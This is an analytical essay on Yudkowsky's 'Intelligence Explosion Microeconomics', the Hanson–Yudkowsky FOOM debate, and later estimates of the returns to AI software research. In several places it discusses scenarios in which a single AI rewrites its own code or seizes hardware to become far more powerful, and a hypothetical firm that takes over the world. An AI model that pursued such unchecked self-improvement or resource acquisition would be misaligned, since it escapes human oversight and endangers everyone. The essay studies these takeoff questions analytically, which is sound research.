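# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and the Case for a Hard Takeoff

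## The intelligence explosion and the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that once machines became better than people at designing machines, they could design still better ones, and so on, until they were soon far more intelligent than people. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, proposed it in 1965. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a 93-page technical report on whether this could happen and how quickly. Much of it continued an argument he had begun in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson also expected machines to transform the world, but he thought growth would speed up across the whole economy, without any single machine getting far ahead of the others.

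### Good's argument

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a single paragraph by Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

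People who discuss the intelligence explosion often treat three claims as one: that machines will exceed humans, that their improvements will feed on one another, and that all this will happen fast. Someone can accept one without the others. Hanson thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, but he gave very low odds to a sudden leap by one machine. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), doubted that the improvements would feed on one another. He argued that smart adults don't get smarter with age, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off. Commenters replied that people cannot edit their own brains, and that a process can level off far above the human range. Those replies are fair, but they don't settle how far machine intelligence would rise before leveling off.

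Feedback can also be real but have almost no effect. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their posts, includes an example from Yudkowsky. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it speeds them up by 20%, and someone runs it on itself. The faster compiler has time to find 20% more speedups, so the next version runs 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8%. The total approaches 25% because each gain produces another only a fifth as large.

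### UberTool

The debate took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary business plan for a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The firm would spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement and keep the results to itself until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. It would then "take over the world." Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

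Hanson used the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood early what to do with it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should pull far ahead of the rest of the world if Engelbart's team could not.

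Yudkowsky replied that a computer gave Engelbart perhaps a 10% advantage on some problems, and that a mouse does not design better mice. He added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was absurdly low for modern office work. Yudkowsky answered that improvement counts only when it goes back into making better tools, and that most office work does not contribute to that.

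The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom was not sure that this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Haggstrom (2013) supposed that writing takes up 2% of research, so that a perfect word processor can save at most that 2%. If the thinking inside an AI makes up 90% and the other 10% stays as slow as before, even infinitely fast thought makes research only ten times faster. For growth to continue, the AI must also find ways to speed up the work outside its own thinking, and Haggstrom asked why the same hope would not apply to word processors. He was still somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky than by Hanson through most of the book.

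### Yudkowsky's closed loop

Yudkowsky based his own case on a distinction between an improver and the things it improves. He treated natural selection and human intelligence as two kinds of "optimization process", meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, an engineer can reliably assemble car parts into a working vehicle, which random assembly would almost never produce.

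Natural selection has produced enormously complex organisms, such as cats and butterflies, through a process that has itself stayed simple. Organisms mutate, reproduce and are selected, and a better cat does not make selection work better. There are a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed the process by letting it recombine genes. Yudkowsky pointed out that biologists organize whole histories of life around these exceptions. Human culture is similar. Scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the human brain has barely changed since the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, could not rewire his brain to follow it, for example.

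An AI that understood its own design would break this pattern, because the system making the improvements would also be the one being improved. If it were asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could solve this as an ordinary programming problem, install the solution in itself, and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

To show what difference this makes, Yudkowsky compared two ways of holding a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total receipts grow in a straight line, y = m·t. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, your holdings grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = m·y, which produces the exponential curve of compound interest. He argued that a trend observed without this feedback is a poor guide to what happens with it, though he did not think anyone could predict a real AI by solving equations like these.

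Yudkowsky argued that human progress had been roughly exponential or faster even though human brains had stayed the same. If progress also improved the brains producing it, he expected that the improvements would either soon fail to produce further ones or take off on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." The second outcome is the hard takeoff, known in the debate as "AI go FOOM." He thought a smooth rise between the two was unlikely because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

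Yudkowsky's example of the first outcome was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could apply those rules to the rules themselves. It became champion at the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, and Lenat could not get it to improve further. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easy at once. He thought an AI that could do AI research as well as its makers would have that insight, and he expected the fastest part of the takeoff to begin at that point.

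Hanson tried to test this account against the past. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them, and he did not think they did. Farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing appeared at around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the theory to be so simple. An ordinary invention can have huge effects by opening the way to others, as farming did for cities and specialized professions. Hanson reasonably asked why, if changes to the improver did not cause past speedups, anyone should expect the next such change to cause one. Yudkowsky could say that no earlier change had closed the loop completely, but then history contains no example of what a closed loop does.

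### Hanson's growth transitions and the em economy

Hanson preferred to start from growth rates. He held that, over the very long run, growth stays steady for ages and then jumps to a faster rate with little warning. He counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expected the next jump to resemble these and, judging by the earlier intervals, thought it might already be overdue.

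In the passage that Yudkowsky quoted during the debate, Hanson forecast a transition of a few years at most, after which the new economy would double every week to month. According to Yudkowsky, a 1998 paper by Hanson gave a doubling time of between a month and a year. Yudkowsky put the present economy's doubling time at sixteen years, so a yearly doubling would mean growth 16 times as fast, a monthly one about 190 times and a weekly one more than 800 times.

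Hanson did not lean on the pattern as heavily as these figures suggest. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Haggstrom was more doubtful still: a handful of events is a very small data set, and Hanson offered little in the way of a mechanism that would make the regularity persist. (Which kind of reasoning to trust, trends or causes, became a dispute of its own.)

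Hanson described in detail the technology he thought most likely to bring the next jump, the em. An em, short for emulation, is a copy of a particular human brain running as software. He guessed that ems would arrive before anyone managed to write an AI by hand. He imagined that once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. One would succeed, perhaps a year ahead of its closest rival, and start making its em cheaper. Large savings would come easily at first, but later ones would be harder to find. The group would start selling ems when one cost less than a skilled worker's wage.

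After that, ems would spread through the economy. Their owners could copy them as needed and run them faster as computers improved. Some ems would work on improving chips and ems, so this scenario also involves feedback, but it runs through markets, suppliers and competing firms. The leading firm might earn trillions, but it would not rule the world, because its rivals would learn from it and catch up.

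Shulman thought that ems could set off an explosion of their own. A project that can run copies of its best engineers no longer needs to hire, and the only thing it lacks is hardware. He wrote *s* for the research done so far, *h* for the amount of hardware and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s).

Shulman argued that steady doubling requires *e* to depend on *s* in a very specific way, and he was right, since *e* has to rise in proportion to *s*. If it rises more slowly, growth falls below exponential, and if it rises faster, growth outruns any exponential. He also expected ten times the hardware to produce an immediate explosion. In the proportional case, it only cuts the doubling time to a tenth, which may or may not be explosive depending on the original doubling time. Hanson objected that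 although selling ems at a profit makes a firm rich, anyone else with money can pay for research as well.

By 7 December Hanson was concluding his side of the debate. He wrote that equations can easily run to infinity if they include only two things that speed each other up. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors affect one another and total growth is still exponential, with rare jumps. He also quantified the insights Yudkowsky seemed to need. Twenty in a row, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million, and he thought even this "nowhere near enough." He found mostly variations on a few old ideas in the AI research he had seen. His main doubt was whether one project could get so far ahead of all the others.

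Yudkowsky answered the next day that Hanson's models were full of closed boxes, each holding a mind much like a human one, cheaper and more numerous but never faster or smarter. This was not quite fair, since Hanson's ems do speed up, and he did imagine people trying to reorganize their minds, though he expected that to be very hard. But the objection does identify their disagreement. Hanson was asking what happens when human-level minds become cheap, while Good's argument concerns minds that are better than human.

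### From the debate to the 2013 report

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in June 2011, and the debate book includes the transcript. They still disagreed when Yudkowsky announced his report in 2013 as the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to their exchange. MIRI's notice *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* described the report as explaining an open problem in the institute's research program.

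The quantitative question is whether an AI can use its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent still, and keep getting large enough returns. Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speedup in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of any that described an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that his own theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics," he asked each side to write down the growth curves it believes in and their underlying causes, and to say which alternatives the historical record has already ruled out, so that people could check the claims against evidence. He did not supply finished models himself.

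Yudkowsky sorts the possible answers by a number *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, which stands for how much further improvement one improvement brings:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", with *k* below 1, each further gain costs exponentially more effort, so self-improvement peters out and life continues mostly as before.
- In the "intelligence combustion", with *k* slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up slowly enough to give people some chance to react.
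- In the "intelligence explosion", with *k* well above 1 and no wait for new chip factories, one AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, and soon becomes able to invent technologies that make it more powerful still.

Yudkowsky attributes the reasoning behind the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account of his view. The three scenarios are points along a spectrum, and most of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" defends the explosion scenario.

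## Returns on cognitive reinvestment: the definition, the formulas and the estimates

Cognitive reinvestment means using thinking to get more or better thinking. An AI could look for better algorithms for itself, or earn money to rent hardware for more copies of itself. The return is what it gets back for its effort, which is the *k* in Yudkowsky's three scenarios. He explains it by comparison with the first nuclear reactor.

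### How large and how soon

Enrico Fermi's team started that reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The neutron level keeps climbing if *k* is above 1 and settles down if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

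The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that decayed some time after the atom had split. The rest, the "prompt" neutrons, had a *k* of only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

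The size of a return and its speed are separate questions. An AI that rewrites its own code might benefit within hours, while one that needs better chips may have to wait years for a factory to be built. Yudkowsky notes that an investor who can keep reinvesting should prefer a return of 0.1% an hour to a hundredfold return in a year. Compounded hourly, 0.1% grows to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to work on its software first, and his hard takeoff scenario requires *k* to be well above 1 when counting only these fast improvements.

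Yudkowsky did not mean the reactor as evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for an AI.

The fizzle occurs when *k* is below 1. Suppose, for example, that an amount of work *w* brings a return of only log(*w*). With *w* = 100 and natural logarithms, the first return is 4.605. Adding that to the original 100 raises the next return to 4.650, and adding 4.650 to the original 100 raises it to 4.651. To three decimal places, all later returns are also 4.651.

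People who expect such returns often argue that most search spaces are exponentially large. Chess partly supports them, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating. But programmers also improve the programs. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher while using a fifth as many floating-point operations per second. The comparison is a little unfair to Deep Blue, which also relied on custom chess chips, but it shows that research can yield good returns even when adding hardware does not.

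### Moore's law with the researchers on the chips

Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asked why minds like that would take as long as human engineers to design the next chip. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going, and suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them.

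Yudkowsky thought faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months, by which time speed is infinite. If the researchers speed up continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, the limit comes sooner. Writing *y* for the thinking they have done, in suitable units, the equation is

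dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(1 − t).

One unit of time here is 18/ln 2 months, so speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky did not believe these dates. He called the calculation just as naive as extending the human trend forever. Real chips have physical limits, and factories and experiments don't run faster because the engineers think faster. If a tenth of each 18-month doubling is spent waiting for factories and experiments, even infinitely fast engineers need 1.8 months per doubling, by the same arithmetic that Haggstrom applied to word processors. Progress would then be very rapid, but it would be exponential and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

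Yudkowsky used the example to support a qualitative conclusion, that chips should improve faster if the researchers are faster. Researchers running at a million times human speed would have as much time to think in about 21 hours as passed between Socrates and Turing. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce their next chip. How much less time they would need depends on how quickly chip design gets harder, which the ordinary graph of Moore's law does not show.

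### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson distrusted such unmeasured quantities. He favored the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that this often works better. For example, the date people finished their Christmas shopping last year is a good guide to when they will finish this year, and the more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate their predictions become. Hanson also thought it was "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and he wanted people to test them on familiar things, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future.

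Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, high inflation went together with low unemployment, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the Fed let inflation rise to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes beneath such a curve, its microfoundations, because the curve may no longer hold when policy changes. Yudkowsky thought that growth curves from human history had the same weakness, since they were all measured while human brains stayed the same.

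I think both warnings are sound, but the Lucas critique supports Yudkowsky's argument less than he needs. It is a reason to distrust the old curve, but it doesn't show which way the new one will bend. He needs microfoundations that somebody can check to show that, and he admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

The outside view is also difficult to apply, because forecasters must choose which past cases to use. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence to Moore's law, and Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry. One online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said have "a 0% success rate". Each choice gives a different forecast, and Yudkowsky saw no way to decide between them. He argued that the method works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, and that it should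 work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from each other.

He also thought Hanson's doubling time of a month to a year was more precise than anyone's knowledge allowed. But he conceded that he was close to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either!", which is a suspicious kind of argument.

To get beyond this, he proposed that researchers formalize the debate in three steps:

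1. Take each participant's position separately and write it as a set of growth curves relating investment to output. State which curves the participant thinks history has ruled out.
2. Build a common model from these pieces, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical facts cause trouble for them.
3. Assign probabilities to a broad range of models, favoring simple ones, update them on the historical record, and see what they predict.

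Yudkowsky expected even the third step to give only a few crude yes-or-no answers. He believed one of them would be yes to a hard takeoff, but did not claim to know how fast it would be.

### A formula for explosion or fizzle

Economists already had an equation that could serve for the first step. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for research across a whole economy, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a given computer can do, and let *L* be the amount of research labor. Then

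dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · L^λ.

Here θ sets the overall pace, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the return to research. If λ is 1, *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets those computers run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. With λ = 1, each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, this gives:

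| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 295 months | no finite total |
| 1 | 1 | 120 months | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 75 months | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 40 months | 41 months |

When *r* is above 1, the formula gives infinite growth in a finite time, which physical limits would prevent. But even at *r* = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years, far longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2008. As with Fermi's pile, the strength of the feedback alone does not determine the speed of growth. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long, and a thousandfold improvement at *r* = 1.2 would take about six months.

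A process with *r* below 1 can also be fast for a while. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They call this a fizzle, but the slowdown is much milder than when growth is logarithmic. At *r* = 0.8, software keeps improving indefinitely, eventually as the fourth power of time.

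### Estimates of *r*

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI published in 2013, was an early attempt to measure software progress. Grace found that in many of the areas she examined, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Estimating *r* also requires knowing how fast research effort grew.

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how many rating points each change adds and record the tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the rating points into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. Its estimate of *r* was 0.83, slightly below the threshold, but the standard error of 0.15 does not rule out a value above it.

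For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing papers. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles with many constraints, and 1.1 for linear programming. The range for computer vision was 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four estimates was clearly above 1. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning also concern the computing power or data needed for training, while the formula requires the cost of running an AI. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole US economy was only about 0.25.

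Eth and Davidson's best guess of *r* for AI software was between 1 and 4. They raised estimates like these, perhaps twofold, to account for improvements made after the main training, such as giving a model tools. They thought another doubling was plausible for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Raising the estimates for these reasons is reasonable, but the size of both increases is largely a matter of judgment. They also expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits, though they see no reason why those limits should be just above human level.

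For language models, counting papers gives a higher answer than for vision or reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report a 90% range entirely above 1. But paper counts leave out much of the work in company laboratories, as well as ideas borrowed from other fields, so they also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Computing for research grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They guessed that computing accounted for about two thirds of research spending. Total research input then grew at

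(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15,

and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96.

That estimate's closeness to the threshold means little. A rate of 1.1 means that software needs a third as much computing power each year for the same result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that the estimates are very uncertain. A tenfold reduction would raise *r* to about 2. The estimate also leaves out research outside OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research in companies, which would mean that including it also raises *r*.

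### Computing power as a bottleneck

All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more and more computers to experiment with. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise while the hardware stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research output, the effective return falls to a third of *r*. The OpenAI estimate would then drop from 0.96 to about 0.32, and all their central estimates would fall below 1.

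This calculation still lets extra researchers make up for a shortage of computers to some extent. If they cannot do so indefinitely, there is a ceiling on how much they can speed up research. Davidson describes one version of this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Under a common economic formula with moderate dependence between labor and computing (ρ = −0.2), even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times. With equal weights on labor and computing, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. This ceiling would prevent an endless explosion, but at that speed a year of present progress would take only 12 days, at least until new ideas become harder to find.

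Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this dependence. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and used changes in the laboratories' mix of computing and staff as computing became cheaper relative to wages to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labor can replace scarce computing. If it is below 1, fixed computing eventually holds research back, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

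Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which favors an explosion. When they accounted for larger AI models needing larger experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor cannot replace large experiments at all.

I would not rely much on either estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although the less favorable model depends on that number.

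The two models reflect a real disagreement about experiments. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that AI researchers can run more of them on the same computers. In Whitfill and Wu's model of large experiments, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments, because they also make the leading AI models effectively larger, and useful experiments have to grow with them. Much then depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. It is less clear that small experiments would reveal which new ideas work at full scale.

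Training time could also slow progress. If each new AI takes months to train, even large improvements arrive late, like Fermi's delayed neutrons. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs.

Work from 2026 has mostly made the models more detailed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes shortages of human labor, of data, and of computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Any of these could weaken the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates cheaper AI from AI that can take over tasks only humans could do before. A million cheap copies are of limited use if they all have to wait for a person to do the remaining work. But that model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it cannot show whether those bottlenecks would stop an explosion.

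Ho and Whitfill think more statistical work on the existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. A laboratory could give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group improves the software, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing at the largest scale would take a full-size training run, which few organizations can afford.

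They also point out that most of these models describe AIs becoming more numerous, while an intelligence explosion is supposed to make them smarter. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Hanson's ems in 2008. Nobody has a good measure of how many ordinary researchers one much smarter researcher is worth. If the number is very large, *r* could be far higher than these estimates. But if intelligence has improved much more slowly than efficiency, *r* could be lower.

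## The report's evidence: human evolution, human science and the value of better minds

Few cases offer evidence of how much a smarter mind is worth. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the evolution of human brains from those of earlier apes and on the record of human science, in which more and more people have worked with much the same brains. He argued that smarter brains did not become steeply harder to evolve on the way to human intelligence, and that better minds are worth more than additional ones. A hard takeoff also requires an AI to turn its thinking into physical power quickly.

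### What the growth of the brain shows

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. The body could use that energy for its immune system instead, so natural selection should push a species toward a balance in which a little more energy would bring the same gain in offspring whether it went to the brain or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking had little use, the brain would shrink, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that additional brain tissue became more valuable as the brain's algorithms improved.

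This growth also rules out one kind of bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals then take 9 + 45 = 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. If some part of the brain had been as hard to expand as the supply of hot dogs, better algorithms elsewhere would have reduced the resources brains needed without making them more powerful.

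The argument does not show how large the returns were. When he announced his report, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth of the brain as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and the mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than an average person, though his head was not visibly larger. Richer food could also have supported larger brains without any better algorithms. Even so, the benefits of the extra tissue must have outweighed its drawbacks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

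### How hard evolution had to work

Yudkowsky estimated that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. He acknowledged the obvious objection that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. He answered that brain size rose linearly or slightly faster over time, and that other species should have been catching up if returns were diminishing.

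Perhaps evolution simply worked much harder on intelligence toward the end. To limit this possibility, Yudkowsky used a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearer a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then

- its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and
- it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the advantages of successive mutations had shrunk steeply, evolution would have almost stopped.

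Mutations that depend on one another also have to spread in sequence. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. If each mutation takes 875 generations to spread, about 340 can spread one after another in 300,000 generations. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs, which fits this limit.

But *s* measures differences in offspring, not intelligence. If everyone wants the cleverest mate available, a tiny difference in cleverness can lead to a large difference in offspring. Yudkowsky accepted that such competition should lower the estimate, because being slightly better at a problem like protein folding brings no outsized reward. He still thought that finding diminishing returns in the record would take a "baroque interpretation". The objection may be stronger than he allowed, because he himself described human brains as mostly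 adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans, and in that kind of contest a small lead is often enough to win.

Luck could also mislead us, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. Yudkowsky compared this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when a typical lock takes ten hours or a hundred. The few who succeed spend about as long on the hardest lock as on the others, so their times don't show which lock was hardest. By the same reasoning, a very improbable step should take a large part of Earth's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short for that, so a lucky step probably came much earlier.

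Yudkowsky expected engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because the intermediate forms are of little use. He would be astonished if engineers who took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* needed another 90 to reach the human level, since they would already have built most of the brain.

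AI has not developed in that order, however. In an online discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky described the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). These systems beat chimpanzees at many tasks without being as deeply intelligent. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to which ones engineers will find hard.

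### Gains that happen only once

Language may explain much of why humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not. It lets people pass on what they learn, so discoveries build up over centuries. If this shared learning was the decisive change, an AI that starts out with human knowledge cannot repeat the leap.

A simple formula reproduces Yudkowsky's example of how this could work. Suppose the achievements of a population that shares its thinking are proportional to the number of minds times the share of each mind's thinking that reaches the others. A hundred million animals that share nothing can achieve only what one of them can. A thousand that share 1% have the equivalent of ten minds, so they can achieve more. But a thousand AIs that share everything have the equivalent of a thousand minds, while a hundred million people who share 1% have the equivalent of a million. On these assumptions,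 it would take a million human-level AIs to match the people.

A similar argument is that people can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, and that there may be no further threshold of this kind. Yudkowsky found this less convincing because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

Yudkowsky's general reply was that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99% of the way past every important threshold. AIs could copy complete skills from one another, which people cannot do. He also asked why, if the ability to share knowledge was a single threshold, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. These arguments make it implausible that all the large gains lie in the past, but they don't show how large the next one would be. He admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

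### Christiano on chimpanzees

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so they should find such changes early and improve their systems more steadily.

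In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that keeps designing better products but forgets to set up a sales department for longer than most real companies would. When it finally sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless for technology because their minds are not general enough. Evolution needed to add only a modest number of genes to turn an ape's mind into one that could eventually build a nuclear plant. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people also worked for chemistry and metallurgy. Yudkowsky argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, this shows that a small change in design can make a mind capable in many fields at once.

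That seems right, but it doesn't show that engineers would find such a change late. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought that simple changes probably existed and asked whether people would fail to find them. We can't settle this by looking at evolution, because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and test whether a change is useful, though they may still fail to think of it.

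Christiano convinced Alexander that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight. Alexander also noted that Yudkowsky kept using the comparison after arguing in 2013 that analogies could not settle the matter. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's argument at length, and writing it made its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

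Yudkowsky expected an AI to gain most from better algorithms and less from running faster or on more hardware. He thought adding separate minds, as human science does, would help least.

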